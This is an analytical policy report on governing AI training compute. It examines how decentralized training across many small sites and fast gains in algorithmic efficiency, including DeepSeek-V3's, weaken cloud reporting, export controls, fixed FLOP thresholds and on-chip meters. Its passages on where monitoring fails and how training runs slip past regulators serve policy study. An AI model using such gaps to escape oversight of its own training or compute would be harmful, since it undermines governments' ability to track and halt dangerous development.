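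Internet training weakens cloud-based controls more than chip-based ones. Cloud-based controls depend on one company seeing enough of a run to recognize it. In the Covenant-72B run, a company might have seen only one participant's machines, typically eight B200s, which are equivalent to fewer than 20 H100s. All 20 participants together had the equivalent of about 360 H100s, less than half the amount that counts as "significant" under the BIS rule. Participants who own their machines don't appear in any cloud company's records.

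Chip-based controls apply to the hardware wherever it is and however its owners connect it. A decentralized run needs at least as many chips as a centralized one, so export licenses still limit it. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can adopt any useful decentralized technique and use it on far more hardware.

Even so, chip-based controls lose some of their value. An export license does not stop the legal owner of a chip from joining a decentralized run. A registry could identify that owner, and an on-chip meter could count the chip's operations, but a regulator would still have to find out which chips were working on the same model. The controls would also weaken if training moved to hardware they do not cover. Macrocosmos plans to add consumer graphics cards and Apple computers to its network, and a registry of data-center chips would omit many of these.

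### Proposed responses

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what governments could do about distributed training if they wanted to keep the option of halting frontier AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper assumes a much stricter system than any now in force, one that bans training above a set threshold and monitors every large cluster.

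Governments first need to know where the chips are. Barnett recommends that they identify existing stockpiles and require new AI chips to prove their location to work. A registry could hold this information. Governments could also restrict direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Keeping chips in a few visible places would strengthen cloud-based controls, but it would also give those companies more power, and many decentralized projects exist to resist that. Kryś and colleagues list reducing the concentration of power as a possible benefit of decentralized training. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if this training stays well behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defenses.

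Another proposal is to limit the memory of clusters that governments do not monitor. Each node in a DiLoCo run holds the whole model, so this would limit the size of model that small clusters could train. This protection may not last, because each chip in the Orion-100B run held only part of the model. If memory limits failed, a government could require monitoring of smaller clusters, but Barnett acknowledges that this would make enforcement harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might evade them.

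Barnett also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles, and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would work best against a company that secretly split a large run among several sites, since its employees would probably know about it. They would be less useful against an open network of anonymous participants in many countries. However, a network that relies on strangers for compute has to advertise, so a government would probably learn of the run even if it could not identify everyone taking part.

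## Whether efficiency gains such as DeepSeek's weaken cloud and chip controls

Unlike decentralized training, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so they could weaken both cloud and chip controls. In January 2025, when DeepSeek appeared to have matched leading American models with far less compute, some commentators concluded that American chip controls had already failed.

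### Access and performance

As algorithms and chips improve, the cost of training a model to a given standard falls. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a developer can reach a given capability for less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends as much as before gets a better model.

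Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After a little over four years, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's first one. But the leader has had the same efficiency gains and still trains its newest model with 100 times as much compute. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A government that oversees the largest clusters would learn of those dangers early and have some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up.

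This advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for software that reads handwritten digits. It also matters less where attack is easier than defense. A leader's better biology model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. And some risky models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

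### How fast efficiency improves

Barnett puts published estimates of efficiency gains at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with two similar results. In image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months, and the falling price of running open models implies a gain of 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

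The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each score fell. The weighted average across scores was a 57-fold drop per year, and the median was 16-fold.

Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher's scores also reflect later refinements such as training in step-by-step reasoning. Scher also measured how fast others match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower can use distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute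 used to train the original.

Scher also had little data. For one score, the estimated rate was 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first with an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. When a critic objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and one other wasteful model, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks.

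Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent credible interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It attributes much of the gain to better training data. A regulator who wants to know how soon others will be able to copy a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate, so 3-fold is probably too low.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

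If a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves r-fold a year, the time until it needs less than a threshold T is:

years = log(C / T) / log(r)

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today and a threshold of 10^25. The last column shows the hardware that would be enough in mid-2032, the earliest date by which chips with built-in meters could be widespread if work on them began now. It assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. Today the same run would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

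| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the capability needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Hardware needed in mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 70 H100s for 100 days |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1 H100 for 9 days |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1 H100 for 42 seconds |

A 60-fold rate surely cannot last long enough to produce the absurd result in the bottom row, and the middle row is also hard to believe. But even the lowest rate, in the top row, is bad enough for a regulator, because the threshold would fail in about two years, while chip meters need at least five and a half. By then, a small company could train the model on old H100s without meters.

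### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula therefore puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, which it calculated from about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. These numbers are plausible because they imply that each chip performed about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or a third of an H100's peak, which is ordinary for a large run. But the $5.6 million covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips.

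The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that the H800 nevertheless matched the performance of the banned H100. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, which it could use for experiments.

V3 was closer to the existing rate of progress than its price suggested. Lin and Heim describe it as a GPT-4-level model, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times as much as V3. But GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and if the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, it would fall about sevenfold in that time.

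### The dispute over export controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) presented the model as evidence that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. American engineers could always add more chips, so they had little reason to economize, while DeepSeek's engineers had to. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better algorithms. The commentary also noted that Chinese companies could buy controlled chips on the black market or remotely use chips in other countries.

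Lin and Heim replied that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that American companies pursue them too. A compute shortage may encourage efficiency, but it also limits how many experiments a company can run. They argued that if having less compute led to better ideas, small startups would lead the field. The startup argument is weak, since startups are also short of money and staff.

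Lin and Heim instead blamed gaps in the rules. The Commerce Department recognized its mistake over the H800 within a month but didn't ban the chip until October 2023. If the department had acted promptly, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed. Lin and Heim also expected American companies to apply DeepSeek's methods on much larger clusters, which is the performance effect.

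Export controls that work only without gaps may not work in practice, because gaps keep appearing. Lin and Heim called the H800 mistake "now corrected" in February 2025, but in December 2026 Rhodium Group still counted smuggling, remote access and American licenses for the H200, a faster chip than the H800, among the ways Chinese companies obtain compute.

Both sides were arguing about who could train such a model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, agreed that efficiency complements compute rather than replacing it, but argued that R1's greatest effect came from its open release. DeepSeek had published the model's parameters and details of its training, so anyone could download R1 and run it. Controls on training compute do not prevent this.

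### Whether compute still decides who leads

If scarcity had made DeepSeek exceptionally efficient, comparisons between developers should show it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of training compute on performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, from the effects of release date and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance.

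DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, the lowest figure among the ten major developers in the study. Microsoft's figure was about 60 times. These estimates are imprecise, some of the compute figures for American models are guesses by outsiders, and the study excluded reasoning models such as R1. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that export controls had given DeepSeek an unusual advantage in efficiency.

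The access effect was very strong below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score of 15 percent, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small developers. Compute therefore determines who has the best model, but it is a poor barrier to capabilities that are a few years old.

It is less clear how far the access effect extends to developers with little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and all those tested together saved less than 90 percent. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was the exception. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers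 moved to better-performing models.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, nearly all of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. If this is right, better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones, and the top row of the table above may overstate what 70 H100s could do.

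This is only partly reassuring. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results are extrapolated a very long way, and they don't cover better data or post-training. The small end of the comparison is also extremely small, at 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under a minute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the large end, so a company training at that scale gets the full benefit of algorithms that work best at scale.

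Past algorithms may also have favored large runs because the leading developers could keep buying more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. That would support Brookings' argument, but it is still a conjecture.

### The gap between the United States and China

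DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still describes computing power as a constraint despite the company's efficiency gains. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he put China 6 to 18 months behind the United States and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent. He told investors that the available compute limits the size of the models DeepSeek can train, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). A founder might well stress a need for more hardware to investors, but DeepSeek had previously described the chip embargo as its main constraint.

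Reports from the autumn disagree about whether the gap is closing. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Osmonbekov (2026) described Chinese developers as catching up through efficiency. Two months later, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could cause them to fall as much as nine months behind, which is well within Liang's range.

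How much Chinese progress depends on distillation is also disputed. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for their progress. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, their low training costs depend on compute that American companies have already used, and American companies could slow them down by restricting access to the models. Chip controls would not prevent distillation, but a developer that depended on it would find it hard to take the lead.

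Rhodium Group's estimate of a twelvefold American lead in compute in 2027 assumes strict enforcement. If President Trump instead let Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers, the firm estimates that the lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. The firm thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

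The formula for thresholds can translate these ratios into time, assuming that Chinese developers share in every efficiency gain, that their compute stays constant, and that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest runs. Without strict enforcement, the estimated gap for 2027 is sixfold, and China would match today's best American model after 20 months if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 9 months if it improves 10-fold. With strict enforcement, the gap would be twelvefold and matching it would take 27 or 13 months, a delay of 4 to 8 months. Chinese compute is growing, which would shorten all of these times.

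### What each control loses

Efficiency gains weaken fixed compute thresholds the most. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP will continue to cover the largest training runs, because leading developers use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to save compute. But it will not continue to cover any particular capability, because developers will need less compute to reach it. Compute was never an exact measure of capability. Mertens and colleagues found that even models from the same company could differ 41-fold in efficiency after adjusting for release date, which is more than the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and California's. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not add to its training compute.

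Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but this would work only for a while. To keep up with a 3-fold annual gain, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 in about four years, low enough to cover the decentralized model Covenant-72B. Two years after that it would be near 10^22, and the law would apply to models smaller than Meta's first LLaMA from 2023. Regulators would then have to deal with universities and small companies whose models are mostly harmless. Lowering the threshold also conflicts with the advice to raise the EU's, since a single threshold cannot rise with the compute used to train frontier models and also fall with the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability.

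Barnett accepts that lower thresholds would eventually fail, since compute-based rules would probably be unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The paper therefore proposes that a government trying to halt AI development should also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, and inspectors could interview them regularly. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and the restrictions would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Restricting research would also be far more intrusive than a reporting rule for large training runs.

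Efficiency gains weaken cloud reporting because they let customers below the reporting threshold train better models. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for example, applies to Chinese customers who use more than about 760 H100s. A customer just below that limit could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. If efficiency keeps improving 3-fold a year, in two years that customer could train an equally good model in two weeks. Cloud companies could check smaller customers too, but they would have to examine many more orders, and a modest training run looks much like other commercial work. Their records would still help identify the customers behind the largest runs.

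Efficiency gains weaken export controls less because these controls do not depend on any one amount of compute. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, however good its algorithms are. The controls delay a country's progress, and faster efficiency gains shorten the delay. They may be worth having if a government can use those months to prepare defenses, but they cannot permanently keep a capability from a country that already has tens of thousands of advanced chips.

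The main weakness of limits built into chips is that they are slow to arrive. A regulator could lower a metered chip's allowance as algorithms improve, which makes metering more flexible than a legal threshold. But each year of efficiency gains makes older, unmetered chips more capable of training a dangerous model.
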